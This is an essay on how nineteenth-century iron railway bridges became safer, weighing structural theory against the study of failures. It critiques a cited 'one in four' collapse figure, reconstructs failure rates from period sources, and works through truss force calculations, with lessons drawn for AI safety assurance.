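# What Made Nineteenth-Century Bridges Safe: Theory, Experience of Failure, and the Lesson for AI Assurance

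## The question, and how an iron bridge carries a load

Iron bridges go back to 1779, when English ironmasters built a 100-foot cast-iron arch over the River Severn at Coalbrookdale. For the next half century there were few iron bridges, and most of them carried roads. Then the railways needed thousands of bridges, and some of the new ones collapsed under trains. The collapses at Ashtabula in Ohio (1876) and over the Firth of Tay in Scotland (1879) each killed scores of people. Later bridges fell far less often. By then, engineers had learned to calculate the forces in a bridge, studied the wreckage of old ones, tested iron in machines, switched to better metal, begun to write down what a bridge must bear, and sent out inspectors. Since all of this happened within a few decades, it is not obvious which change did the most to make bridges safer.

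People now cite this history in arguments about artificial intelligence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI systems to offer quantified guarantees of safety, and they cite bridges as a precedent. They say that about a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later brought the rate down. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a similar case from steam engines, where accidents at extreme pressures and temperatures made a better theory of heat necessary. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) instead sorts past engineering disasters by the organisational faults that contributed to them and looks for the same faults in AI development. AI developers may need a theory they do not yet have if theory made bridges safe, but they could make a good deal of progress by recording and correcting failures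 if bridges became safe through the study of collapses.

Both camps want better AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the work as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and assigns it to developers, firms that deploy AI and independent assessors. One product of this work is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The paper traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The stated use matters as much for AI as for a bridge, since a bridge that safely carries pedestrians may not carry a locomotive. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on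 Chinese safety terminology, similarly argues that a reviewer of AI has to ask which claim someone is making, within what system boundary, against which risk and on what evidence.

### Pushing, pulling and bending

When a person stands in the middle of a plank laid across a ditch, the plank sags, so its top surface shortens a little and its bottom surface stretches. Bending combines compression at the top, where the load squeezes the plank, with tension at the bottom, where the load pulls it apart.

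The engineer William Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson* (1864), explained the beam as a combination of an arch and a suspension chain. An arch is in compression throughout and pushes its ends outwards, so it needs massive supports. A suspension chain is in tension throughout and pulls its ends inwards, so builders have to anchor it in the ground. In a beam, the push along the top and the pull along the bottom are equal and opposite, so they cancel within the beam and the supports only have to hold up the weight.

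The iron halfway down a beam does little to resist bending, so engineers put most of the metal into a top and a bottom flange and joined the two with a thin upright web, which gives a girder its I shape. For the same load and span, doubling the distance between the flanges halves the force in each.

A truss saves still more material by replacing the solid web with an open frame of straight bars, mostly in triangles. Three bars pinned at the corners cannot change shape unless one changes length, whereas four can fold flat. Each bar is therefore mainly pulled or pushed along its length, which makes the forces much easier to calculate than in a solid beam.

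In a suspension bridge the roadway hangs from cables or chains that run over towers to anchorages on the banks. A little iron can carry a large load in tension, so these bridges reached spans that no other type could. But a hanging chain changes shape as a load moves along it. Pole thought this put suspension bridges "quite out of the question" for railways. He overstated the problem slightly, since John Roebling had completed one for trains at Niagara in 1855, with a span of 821 feet. Roebling stiffened it by hanging a deep timber girder from the cables.

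Unlike a part in tension, a part in compression can buckle. A thin ruler pushed at both ends bows sideways and folds long before its material crushes. Buckling depends on how long and slender the part is as well as on the strength of the metal, so designers set lower stress limits for long struts. The article *Bridges* in the eleventh edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica gives the limits for the steel Dufferin Bridge in India as 6.5 tons per square inch for the bottom members and 5 for verticals and long parts in compression.

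### Stress and the margin for safety

Those limits are stresses. Stress is force divided by the area of material that carries it, and nineteenth-century writers often called it "strain". The American engineer George Vose gave figures for wrought iron in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887). A bar of the best wrought iron, one inch square, will hold about 60,000 pounds before it breaks. Between 25,000 and 30,000 pounds, it passes its elastic limit, the stress beyond which metal does not return to its original shape. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers recommended a working stress, the highest stress a designer allows in normal use, of 10,000 pounds per square inch for iron in tension in a railroad bridge.

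Suppose one bar of a truss has to hold 20,000 pounds of dead load (its share of the bridge's own weight) and 40,000 pounds of live load (its share of the train's weight). The total is 60,000 pounds, so at the committee's working stress the bar needs a cross-section of six square inches. That bar would break at 360,000 pounds, so its factor of safety, the breaking load divided by the greatest load expected in use, is six.

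Vose disliked the term, with some reason. Iron that has stretched permanently is already unfit for a bridge, so the margin that matters is measured to the elastic limit, and in the example it is only two and a half to three. After the railroad bridge at Tariffville, Connecticut, fell, tests on its iron rods gave a breaking stress of 47,560 pounds per square inch. The stress in service could reach 22,000, which made the factor of safety about 2.2. But the elastic limit was only 19,000, so the rods could stretch permanently in service. Vose blamed the poor quality of the iron. The low elastic limit may not be the full explanation, since the rods also snapped under a single hammer blow, much as cast iron would.

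A factor of safety also has to cover whatever the calculation leaves out. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which borrows the idea for AI, points out that a designer's computer model gives every piece of steel exactly the same strength. According to the paper, the designer can know that a factor of three is enough from working within a "safety culture", not from an equation alone.

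Much depended on the metal:

- Cast iron, which founders pour into moulds, is strong in compression but weak and brittle in tension, and large castings often hid flaws. *Instructions on Modern American Bridge Building* gave it a working strength of 25,000 pounds per square inch in compression and 4,500 in tension.
- Wrought iron, which ironworkers rolled into bars and plates, is tougher and far better in tension. The same manual allowed it 15,000 pounds in tension, half as much again as the civil engineers' committee, and 11,000 in compression.
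- Mild steel is stronger and tougher than wrought iron and largely displaced it in bridges after 1880. Early steel could be treacherous, because small differences in composition or heat treatment made large differences in quality.

Wrought iron cost about twice as much as cast iron, according to Invention & Technology's *The Golden Age Of The Iron Bridge*, so American builders commonly used cast iron for the parts in compression and wrought iron for the parts in tension. This practice was sound only if the builder knew which parts would be in compression and which in tension under every load.

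### Why railways made the problem new

A road bridge of the 1820s carried coaches and carts, which could slow down if the bridge swayed. Railways needed large numbers of level, rigid bridges that locomotives could cross at speed, and they needed them quickly. The railway engineer Robert Stephenson estimated that builders had put up at least 25,000 railway bridges in the United Kingdom by 1856. Few of the designers can have had much experience with such bridges.

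Live load also mattered more than it had before. On a long bridge, the structure itself makes up much of the total weight, which is steady and easy to calculate. Most of the load on a short railway bridge is the train, which arrives suddenly. Vose reckoned that a fast-moving load had twice the effect of the same load at rest. Later measurements by the American engineer F. E. Turneaure, reported in Encyclopaedia Britannica, showed a smaller effect. At 40 or 50 miles an hour, a train bent girders shorter than 50 feet about 40 to 50 per cent further than a standing train did, and 75-foot girders about 25 per cent further. The bar in the example, sized for a stationary train at 10,000 pounds per square inch, would be stressed to about 13,300 with an extra 50 per cent on the live load, and to about 16,700 by Vose's rule. Good iron would survive either stress, but the Tariffville iron would have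 little strength to spare.

Trains also grew heavier. Designers of the earlier girder bridges assumed a live load of one ton per foot of track, when locomotives weighed 35 to 45 tons. By the end of the century the heaviest British passenger engines weighed nearly 99 tons. Their weight rested on a few axles, so on a 20-foot span it had the effect of 3.2 tons per foot. A bridge could therefore become unsafe even if its structure hadn't changed. Roebling's Niagara bridge was dismantled in 1896–97 because it was too weak for the traffic. Any fall in the rate of collapse happened despite the heavier trains, so design and upkeep must have improved more than a count of accidents alone would suggest.

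### Five candidate causes

Structural theory uses a structure's shape, loads and material to calculate the forces in it and predict when its parts will fail. Its great advantage is that an engineer can apply it to a bridge before it is built. Early American truss builders mostly worked without it and chose the size of each part based on study models or past failures.

Failure experience is what engineers learned from structures that broke in service. In a deliberate test, someone loads a sample, a model or a full-size part under controlled conditions, often until it breaks, and so knows the load that broke it. After a bridge collapses, an engineer usually has to infer that load. Better metal belongs with testing because testing machines let buyers reject bad iron, although ironmakers could also improve their product for reasons unrelated to bridges.

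A specification is a document that sets the loads, working stresses, material quality and workmanship a bridge must meet. It need not contain new knowledge. It makes a builder who may know little follow the judgement of someone who knows more, though it does not remove the need for judgement. Theodore Cooper printed a motto on the title page of his *General Specifications for Iron and Steel Railroad Bridges and Viaducts* (1890) to the effect that even the most perfect rules need "professional intelligence and common sense".

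Inspection means examining an actual bridge for defects, during construction or afterwards. Vose believed efficient inspection would easily catch the defects behind nearly all bridge disasters. Yet he conceded that no ordinary inspection would have found the weakness at Tariffville, since bad iron can look like good iron. A proper specification, faithfully carried out, would have prevented it. The Cincinnati Southern Railway's specification required an elastic limit of at least 25,000 pounds per square inch, and the Tariffville rods would have failed that requirement at the first test.

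The causes can be defined separately, but they are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, engineers long thought any iron structure amply safe if the stress from dead and live load together stayed below the old British limit for wrought iron, 5 tons (11,200 pounds) per square inch. But in about 1860, Benjamin Baker, later one of the designers of the Forth Bridge, learned of a number of girders of ordinary strength that had fractured under a service of one train every five minutes. He told the British Association in 1885 that hundreds of bridges that carried twenty trains a day in perfect safety would quickly break down under twenty an hour.

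The German engineer August Wöhler supplied the measurements, by loading bars over and over again. A bar that takes a load and loses it, an indefinite number of times, breaks at roughly 0.6 of the stress needed to break it in one gradual pull. If the load pulls and pushes it equally by turns, the figure is about a third. Two other engineers, Launhardt and Weyrauch, fitted formulas to such results. For wrought iron, with a factor of safety of three, they give a working stress in tons per square inch of

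f = 4.4 × (1 + φ/2)

where φ is the lowest stress in the part divided by the highest, and counts as negative if the part is sometimes in tension and sometimes in compression. Under a steady load φ is 1 and the limit is 6.6 tons. If the load comes and goes completely, φ is 0 and the limit is 4.4. For a part that goes from full tension to equal compression, φ is −1 and the limit drops to 2.2. The flat rule of 5 tons had been stricter than necessary for the heavy, steady loads of a long bridge and too lax for a short one under frequent trains.

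The formula is a curve fitted to test results, so it is doubtful whether it counts as structural theory. But using it requires theory, because finding φ means calculating the force in each part as the train moves across. The stress limits for the steel Forth Bridge followed the same pattern. They were 5 tons where the stress often rose from nothing to its maximum, and 3.3 tons where tension and compression often alternated. A figure like 3.3 takes up only a line in a specification, but it is based on broken girders, laboratory tests and calculation. Written limits did not always help. The Board of Trade, the government department that approved British railway bridges, had its own stress rules, and Encyclopaedia Britannica complained that they hampered builders who wanted to adopt more rational ones.

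## How many bridges fell

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, claims that a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed. It puts the later rate at less than 0.4 per cent per decade and credits theory for the drop, which would be an improvement of more than sixtyfold. It cites the historian David McCullough for the first number and the civil engineer Wesley Cook for the second. The first number is almost certainly wrong, and the second measures something different.

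### Where "one in four" came from

McCullough's number comes from a footnote in *The Great Bridge*, a history of the Brooklyn Bridge. The blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020) quotes it. McCullough wrote that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built", and that some two hundred more fell in the 1880s. Taken literally, this compares the number of bridges that fell with the number built over the same period. The fallen bridges could be of any age, so the ratio doesn't show that a quarter of the new ones fell. Dalrymple and colleagues turned the comparison into a much stronger claim about what became of the bridges built in the 1870s.

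The figure of forty a year probably comes from Vose, who wrote in 1887 that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year. Vose seems to have added two round numbers and divided by ten. Over two hundred railroad bridges had broken down in the past ten years, Vose wrote, and bridge-builders thought at least two hundred highway bridges had too. Vose doesn't list the railroad failures and thought the highway estimate was far too low. The ten years could be the 1870s or could run into the mid-1880s, because most of the text had appeared earlier in a trade paper and Vose still calls the Tay disaster of December 1879 "recent".

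Vose gives no figure corresponding to one in four. He had no total for the country's bridges and said only that the number was very large. McCullough's footnote, as quoted, cites no source for the fraction either.

The fraction also appears in a computing lecture, where it applies to the iron truss railroad bridges of the 1800s. This version is even harder to reconcile with Vose's figures. Half of his four hundred failures were on roads, and he estimated that a dozen wooden bridges fell for every iron one. At that ratio, only about 31 of the four hundred were iron. Vose also wrote, inconsistently, that most of the fallen highway bridges were new iron ones, which would mean more than a hundred. Neither count is compatible with the loss of a quarter of the country's iron railroad trusses, unless there were very few of them.

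If four hundred failures were a quarter of all the bridges built, Americans built only 1,600 bridges in ten years, on roads and railroads together. *The American Railway* (Clarke, Voorhees and colleagues, 1889) reports that a single railroad company, the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul, had 7,896 bridges in about 1888. Most were small wooden trestles and many were probably newer than 1880, but it is very unlikely that the whole country built only a fifth of that number in a decade.

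### A rate from counted bridges

According to a chapter by the bridge engineer Thomas Curtis Clarke in the same book, American railroads had an estimated 208,749 bridges in 1888. Of these, 61,562 were truss spans and 147,187 were wooden trestles, which carry the track on rows of timber legs.

The total's precision is misleading, because someone seems to have scaled it up from one company's figures. The country had about 150,000 miles of railroad, which gives 1.39 bridges per mile. The St. Paul company had the same ratio, and the average truss span is 93 feet in both sets of figures. But the St. Paul had one truss span for every eight miles of line, while the national estimate has one for every two and a half, so the true number of truss spans could be less than a third of Clarke's figure. The St. Paul's chief engineer also counted as a bridge every opening not covered with earth, except cattle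 guards, even if it was only ten feet across.

The bridge count has to be scaled down to get a failure rate for Vose's decade, when there were fewer railroads. Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads* gives yearly figures, which average about 69,700 miles for 1871 to 1880 and about 98,700 for 1877 to 1886. If there were as many bridges per mile then as in 1888, the 1870s network would have had about 69,700 × 0.41 = 28,600 truss spans on average, and two hundred failures in ten years would be 0.7 per cent of them. The table gives the failure rate for three ways of counting bridges and for both possible decades.

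| What counts as a bridge | Average number, 1871–80 | Share that fell, if Vose meant 1871–80 | Share that fell, if Vose meant 1877–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All railroad bridges and trestles | 97,000 | 0.21% | 0.15% |
| Truss spans, from the national estimate | 28,600 | 0.70% | 0.49% |
| Truss spans, at the St. Paul company's density | 8,600 | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The top row is right only if Vose's count of two hundred included trestles, and he doesn't say whether it did. The other two rows are better estimates for what people usually mean by a bridge. They could still be too low, since a bridge may have several spans and Vose must have missed some failures. If the average truss bridge had two spans and Vose missed half the failures, the highest figure in the table would rise to about 9 per cent, which is still far below 25 even though every assumption favours a high rate. At the St. Paul's density,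 a loss of one truss span in four would have required more than 2,100 failures in the decade.

A range of roughly 0.5 to 2.3 per cent per decade seems fair for railroad truss spans, with a good chance that the true rate is somewhat higher. We can't calculate a rate for highway bridges from these figures, because there is no count of standing bridges to set against Vose's estimate of failures. The gap is serious, since Vose thought highway bridges were worse than railroad bridges and had some alarming examples. The builder of an iron highway bridge put up at Groveland, Massachusetts, in 1871–72 guaranteed each span for 165 tons, but in January 1881 one span broke under a single team and a little snow. That bridge was built in the 1870s and failed within ten years, unlike the Ashtabula bridge, which was at least eleven years old when it fell.

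### Bridges that broke and bridges that trains knocked down

Many failures had little to do with whether the designer had calculated the forces correctly. Clarke thought most bridge accidents were caused by derailed trains, which hit the trusses and knocked them down. Vose blamed defective floors for at least half of the most disastrous railroad failures. On many bridges the cross-ties under the rails were short and far apart. An engine that left the track ran off the ends of the ties, dropped into the open space beside them and usually wrecked the bridge.

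In a dispute in the Railroad Gazette, an American trade paper, the editor claimed that no iron bridge by a leading American engineer or firm had ever given way, and listed six failures among bridges by reputable builders. Ewing Matheson, an English bridge manufacturer, went through the six in a letter of June 1874. Derailed trains had knocked down three, two had wooden beams that rotted, and only one, designed for a light load, failed under a heavy one. Six cases that an editor chose to defend American builders can't establish a proportion, but they are consistent with Clarke and Vose's view that derailment was a leading cause.

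If derailments caused half of the railroad failures, the rate for truss spans drops to about 0.25 to 1.2 per cent per decade. This correction is rough because Vose's figure of half refers to the worst disasters, and the remaining failures include rot, fire and flood. Clarke called the wooden trestles "a constant source of danger" from decay, burning and derailed trains. Burned trestles and piers undermined by rivers are real failures that kill people, but better truss calculations would not have prevented them.

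It is also unclear which failures to attribute to derailment, because writers disagreed about the causes of the same collapses. *Bridge Guards*, a chapter from a nineteenth-century book on railroad accidents, says that the Ashtabula bridge gave way without a derailment and that a derailment probably caused the collapse at Tariffville. But McCullough thought derailed wheels had probably torn up the floor at Ashtabula, and Vose blamed bad iron at Tariffville.

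Matheson would have objected to the sorting itself. He wrote that English engineers made their bridges strong enough to survive a derailed train, so a bridge that such a train could knock down was badly designed. He has a point, but Vose recommended long, closely spaced ties, guard timbers beside the rails and more room between the trusses. An engineer could work out these remedies by looking at wrecks, without any new mathematics.

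### Per year, per crossing or per passenger

The rates so far are per bridge over a period of time, and a rate per crossing can look very different. A truss span with the middle rate in the table for 1871–80 had about a 1 in 1,430 chance of falling in any one year. With twenty trains a day, it would fall once in about 10 million crossings. With twenty trains an hour and the same yearly rate, it would fall once in about 250 million. The busier bridge looks 24 times safer per crossing, although both are equally likely to fall in a given year.

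Whether the busy bridge is safer depends on what makes bridges fail. Baker warned that repeated loading can break iron that would hold a steady load, so a bridge that survives 24 times as many trains has done much better. Floods and rot do not depend on the number of trains, and for them the rate per crossing mostly measures how busy the line is. Because American traffic grew along with the number of bridges, a falling rate per crossing could reflect either better bridges or more trains per bridge.

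The death rate per passenger depends heavily on which train is on a bridge when it falls. In February 1879 a 110-foot iron span at Wilmington, Illinois, fell under a train of empty coal cars. Three cars dropped more than thirty feet, but nobody was hurt. That November a span of the large bridge over the Missouri at St. Charles fell at night under a freight train, killing two brakemen and two drovers. Vose found no newspaper comment on the first accident and none outside Missouri on the second. A passenger train on either bridge could have produced another Ashtabula. Both accidents count toward the yearly rate of bridge failures but add no passenger deaths.

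Railroads could look safe or dangerous depending on whether one counted deaths or fallen bridges. Clarke assured readers that railways killed fewer people each year than falls from windows did. Even if he was right, twenty railroad bridges could still have fallen every year. An engineer who wants to know whether bridge design is improving needs the rate of collapse per bridge, preferably broken down by bridge type and cause. The chance of dying on the journey is more useful to a passenger deciding whether to take the train.

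### What the modern rate counts

Cook's estimate of 128 collapses a year has a much better basis than McCullough's. Cook, Barr and Halling (2013) published the failure-rate work as a journal article, which uses a database of American bridge failures to model the national rate. The federal inventory has inspection data for more than 610,000 bridges, so about 1 in 4,800 collapses each year, or 0.21 per cent per decade. That is about half the 0.4 per cent in Dalrymple and colleagues.

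It is also the same as the top row of the table for 1871–80. The match is a coincidence, and Cook's bridges carry roads, while Vose's two hundred carried trains. Still, the comparison depends heavily on the denominator. American bridges have not become any safer if we count every little trestle of the 1870s, but the modern rate is about two to eleven times lower if we count only truss spans. None of these comparisons gives anything like a sixtyfold improvement.

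Water causes over half of the recorded modern failures. Floods carry bridges away, and fast currents scour the riverbed from around the piers. Cook and colleagues put the rate of such collapses at about 1 in 6,600 bridges a year and found that it did not depend on the bridge's age. They also found that changes in design specifications and maintenance rules had not significantly reduced the failure rate. These findings count against citing Cook as evidence of what theory achieved. They don't show that theory achieved nothing, because the data come from recent collapses and don't cover the years between 1870 and 1900.

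A bridge's risk of collapse depends heavily on its condition. *Observations and Trends among Collapsed Bridges in New York State* (2017) found that 46 per cent of the collapsed bridges it examined were already rated structurally deficient, meaning inspectors had found a major part in poor condition. It estimates that about 1 in 1,200 deficient bridges collapses each year. Over a decade that is 0.8 per cent, four times Cook's average and slightly above the middle estimate for the truss spans of the 1870s. Today's national average combines many sound bridges with fewer poor ones, and the average for the 1870s must have done the same.

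Even now, most collapses seem to go unrecorded. Montalvo and Cook's *Validating Common Collapse Conjectures in U.S. Bridges* uses a New York State Department of Transportation database that lists 428 collapses for 1992–2014. That is about 19 a year, or one in seven of the 128 a year that Cook estimates. If a transport department misses that many today, Vose probably missed some too in his figure of "over two hundred" for the railroads.

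### Whether the records show a decline

McCullough's footnote implies that failures halved, from about four hundred in the 1870s to about two hundred in the 1880s. This evidence is weak because Vose also gives two hundred for the railroads and two hundred for the highways, and McCullough's later figure may be one of these with a different date. Vose was still writing in 1887 that forty bridges fell every year.

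If twenty railroad bridges fell every year from 1880 to 1886, the rate per mile dropped by about a third, because the railroads grew from 82,146 to 125,185 miles by Cain's count. But some of that drop could have come from replacing wood with iron. The wooden Howe truss had been standard until about 1870. By 1888, according to Clarke and colleagues, probably three quarters of the truss spans were iron or steel. If wooden bridges fell much more often, as Vose believed, replacing them would have lowered the overall rate even if nobody learned to design a better iron bridge.

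The most accessible list of failures, the Bridge Owners' Forum's *Bridge Failure Database*, shows the opposite trend. It has 52 entries from before 1900, the earliest from 1444. The count rises from 6 for the 1870s to 14 for the 1880s and 18 for the 1890s, and the American entries alone rise from 2 to 5 to 6. Taken as a series, these counts would suggest that bridges were becoming more dangerous.

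The database can help an engineer learn how bridges fail, but it is very little help in working out how often they do, because it is not a complete count. Its only American entries for the 1870s are Ashtabula and St. Charles, while Vose's figures suggest that about four hundred bridges fell. It leaves out Tariffville and the highway bridge at Dixon, Illinois, where Vose put the dead at sixty. The Bridge Owners' Forum also warns that its data may contain inaccuracies. It took its entry for a truss bridge that fell at Chester in 1893, for example, from a German book on structural failures published in 2000. The entry lists the cause as human error: a train ran onto the bridge after some of the load-bearing parts had been removed.

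British evidence is no firmer. Matheson, defending English designs against American criticism, claimed in 1874 that he knew of fewer than three failures of iron railway bridges since British railways began. The Tay bridge fell five years later, and the forum's database lists failures of cast-iron bridges at Inverythan in 1882 and Norwood Junction in 1891. Stephenson's estimate of 25,000 British railway bridges is little help in calculating a failure rate, because it covers railway bridges in general and Matheson counted only iron ones.

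A reliable series of failure rates would need failures recorded by the same rules each year, the cause of each one, and a count of the bridges of each type in use. None of the totals from Vose, McCullough or the Bridge Owners' Forum meets that standard, so they can't establish how far the failure rate fell before 1900, or when. The best places to look for better data are the accident lists in the American trade press, the reports of state railroad commissions and the British Board of Trade's returns. Aldrich's *Death Rode the Rails* (2006) also has a chapter on American bridge design and failure from 1840 to 1900.

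These records have limits too. The United States had no continuous record of railroad accidents before 1873, and the Board of Trade's official reports date only from 1870, so neither covers many years before the great disasters. The state commissions varied widely. Vose counted 25, but nine consisted of a single man, some of them paid $500 a year. All of these sources deal with railways, so they would not cover the highway bridges, which made up at least half of Vose's forty a year.

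## What structural theory could calculate, and by when

The accident records are too patchy to show when bridges became safer. The history of structural theory is much better documented, and its dates are useful because a method can't have made bridges safer before anyone had worked it out. By about 1850, an engineer who knew the published methods could calculate the forces in an ordinary truss. Calculating how much force a part could take before it failed was much harder, particularly for parts in compression, and engineers relied on tests for this throughout the century.

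### From beams to trusses

The French engineer Claude-Louis Navier published his lectures on bending in 1826. His theory uses the bending moment, which measures how strongly the loads bend a beam at a given point. An engineer finds it by multiplying each force on one side of the point by its distance from the point, then subtracting the total for forces that turn the beam one way from the total for those that turn it the other. The force in each flange of a girder is roughly the bending moment divided by the girder's depth. Navier noted that the same calculation works for a truss with parallel chords, the long members along its top and bottom edges.

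Navier also analysed beams that run over several supports. Charlton (1987), in *Innovation in Structural Theory in the Nineteenth Century*, considers this perhaps the main advance for engineering practice before 1850. It reached British engineers through Henry Moseley's textbook of 1843, and Robert Stephenson's team used it for a railway bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales. The bridge was made of wrought-iron tubes, with two spans of 460 feet. A separate tube across each gap would have bent most in the middle under its own weight. Instead, the builders jacked the tubes out of line by a calculated amount and then riveted them together over the piers, so that the bending moment was the same at mid-span as over the supports. In a long uniform span, this halves the greatest bending moment from the bridge's own weight. The builders probably could not have found the right amount of jacking by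 trial and error.

The most important figure for trusses is Squire Whipple, an American engineer and instrument maker who patented an iron truss with an arched top in 1841. According to STRUCTURE's *The Whipple Bowstring Truss*, he calculated the loads in its parts but did not publish his method until 1846–47. He also put 900 pounds on a six-foot model, one twelfth of full size, and multiplied by 12² to get 129,600 pounds for the real truss. That scaling is reasonable for the traffic, but a full-size bridge weighs 12³, or 1,728, times as much as its model and is only 144 times as strong, so the test understated the importance of the bridge's own weight.

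STRUCTURE credits Whipple with the first correct method for finding the load in every member of a truss, but his priority is debatable. Charlton notes that the Scottish scientist John Robison had balanced the forces at the joints of simpler timber frames much earlier, and believes that Jourawski, an engineer in Russia, wrote a treatise on the subject in the same year as Whipple.

The method relies on the fact that a horizontal bar can't hold up a weight, so the inclined and upright bars have to do it. Whipple, in *Elementary and Practical Treatise on Bridge Building*, the enlarged edition of 1873, gives a rule for an inclined bar of length l that rises a height v over a horizontal distance h. If it supports a weight W, then

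force along the bar = W × l/v

sideways force at its ends = W × h/v

The closer a bar is to horizontal, the more force it must carry to hold up the same weight. The engineer starts at a joint where only two forces are unknown, calculates them from the condition that the forces at the joint must balance, and moves on to the next joint.

### One truss, joint by joint

Thomas and Caleb Pratt patented their truss in 1844. Its diagonals slope down towards the middle of the span and work in tension, while most of its uprights work in compression. Suppose a Pratt truss has six panels, each 20 feet long and 20 feet deep, and carries 20 tons at each of its five inner lower joints. Call the lower joints L0 to L6 from left to right, and the upper joints U1 to U5, with U1 above L1. An inclined end post runs from L0 up to U1. Each inclined bar is 28.3 feet long and set at 45 degrees, so by Whipple's rule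 the force along it is 1.414 times the weight it supports, and the horizontal part of that force equals the weight.

1. The loads add up to 100 tons and the truss is symmetrical, so each support pushes up with 50 tons.
2. At L0, only the end post can balance the 50 tons from the support. It carries 50 × 1.414 = 70.7 tons of compression. It also pushes outwards with 50 tons, so the bottom chord has to hold it in with 50 tons of tension.
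3. At L1, the load hangs from the vertical bar above, which carries 20 tons of tension. The bottom chord still carries 50 tons on the far side of the joint.
4. At U1, the end post pushes up with 50 tons and the vertical bar pulls down with 20. The diagonal to L2 has to pull down with the other 30, so its tension is 30 × 1.414 = 42.4 tons. The end post pushes the joint towards the middle with 50 tons and the diagonal pulls it the same way with 30, so the top chord pushes back with 80 tons.
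5. At L2, the diagonal lifts 30 tons but the load is only 20, so the post above pushes down with 10. The diagonal also pulls outwards with 30 tons, in addition to the 50 in the outer part of the bottom chord. The next length of the chord therefore carries 80 tons of tension.
6. At U2, the post pushes up with 10 tons, so the diagonal to L3 pulls down with 10 and has a tension of 14.1 tons. Its sideways pull of 10 raises the compression in the top chord from 80 to 90 tons.
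7. At L3, in the middle, the diagonals from the two sides each lift 10 tons, which together support the load of 20. The vertical bar above has nothing to do.

The last joint is a check, because an earlier arithmetical mistake would probably have left a force unbalanced there. Navier's beam rule provides another check. The bending moment at mid-span is 50 × 60 − 20 × 40 − 20 × 20 = 1,800 ton-feet. Dividing by the 20-foot depth gives 90 tons for the top chord. At U2, 40 feet from the support, the moment is 50 × 40 − 20 × 20 = 1,600 ton-feet, which gives 80 tons for the bottom chord.

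But a train doesn't load all five joints at once. If only L1 and L2 are loaded, the right-hand support takes one sixth of the first load and two sixths of the second, or 10 tons in all. Those 10 tons have to cross the panel between L2 and L3, where the only diagonal would have to carry them in compression, and a thin iron bar would buckle. So the builder adds a counter, a second diagonal sloping the other way, from L2 up to U3. A calculation with every joint loaded gives the counter no force, and a designer who stopped there might leave it out.

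Whipple had a quick way to find the worst case for each diagonal. He wrote the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on above the joints and kept a running total. In this truss the totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. Multiplying a sixth of each total by 20 tons gives the greatest weight that each successive diagonal, and finally the end post, has to support.

| Part | Force with all five joints loaded (tons) | Greatest force as the load crosses (tons) |
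|---|---|---|
| End post | 71, compression | 71, compression |
| Middle of top chord | 90, compression | 90, compression |
| Middle of bottom chord | 80, tension | 80, tension |
| Diagonal U1–L2 | 42, tension | 47, tension |
| Diagonal U2–L3 | 14, tension | 28, tension |
| Post U2–L2 | 10, compression | 20, compression |
| Counter L2–U3 | 0 | 14, tension |

The table treats the whole 20 tons as live load. With some dead load the difference between the columns would be smaller, but the full train would still be the worst case for the chords and a partial one the worst case for the diagonals near the middle. Later, in 1862, Charles Hinton of the New York Central Railroad proposed calculating with the weight on each wheel instead of an evenly spread load. Invention & Technology reports that American railroads quickly adopted this.

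Theory also helped engineers save iron. Whipple compared designs by multiplying the force in each bar by its length, which gives a rough measure of the metal the bar needs. For a seven-panel truss as deep as its panels are long, his figures add up to about 107 units for the arched type he had patented and 95 for one with a straight top. Calculation had led him to a shape that needed less metal than his own patented one. Such calculation could make bridges cheaper without making them safer, if the designer used the whole gain to reduce the iron.

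Some evidence suggests that structural theory could also identify a dangerous type of bridge. *Rider Bridge Failure, New York & Erie Railroad 1850* (Griggs, 2019) describes an article of November 1847 in which Whipple examined a popular iron bridge patented by Nathaniel Rider. Whipple calculated that a load of 1,000 pounds per foot would stress some of its wrought iron to more than 26,000 pounds per square inch, about the elastic limit. His own designs would carry twice that load at 10,000 pounds per square inch. On 31 July 1850 a Rider bridge in Pennsylvania fell under a livestock train and killed three men, a week after it was inspected and pronounced perfectly safe. Other Rider bridges soon failed too, but some lasted a long time, so the calculation could show that the type had too little margin but not which bridge would fall or when.

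Herman Haupt, another American engineer, also checked a Rider bridge. He found that its chords were weaker than its ties and that it needed heavier parts to carry a ton per foot besides its own weight. Haupt's *General Theory of Bridge Construction* came out in 1851, and The Online Books Page's *More about Herman Haupt* lists further editions in 1866 and 1886. American engineers in the 1850s thus had at least two books that explained how to calculate a truss.

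### Drawing the forces, and what balance can't settle

Working through a large truss by arithmetic is slow. Graphic statics replaces the arithmetic with a scale drawing in which the length of each line represents the size of a force. If the forces at a joint balance, their lines form a closed figure. For joint L0 in the example, the engineer draws a vertical line 50 units long for the support force, then a line parallel to the end post from one end and a horizontal line from the other. The three lines form a triangle, and the engineer measures 70.7 for the post and 50 for the chord.

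Finding forces by drawing was an old idea, and Whipple used such drawings himself. Karl Culmann taught the method widely on the Continent in the 1860s, and in Britain William Rankine and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell both published versions for trusses in 1864. Maxwell's version combined the figures for all the joints into one diagram, where a mistake usually showed up as a gap. The drawings gave the same answers as Whipple's sums. Their main benefit was to let an ordinary drawing office get those answers quickly and check them.

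Neither method can solve a structure that has more bars than it needs for balance. Whipple ran into this problem with a truss in which the load could reach the supports by two routes through the diagonals. Depending on the route, one diagonal carried either five sevenths of a panel's load or all of it. He admitted that the route taken was "a matter involved in a degree of uncertainty".

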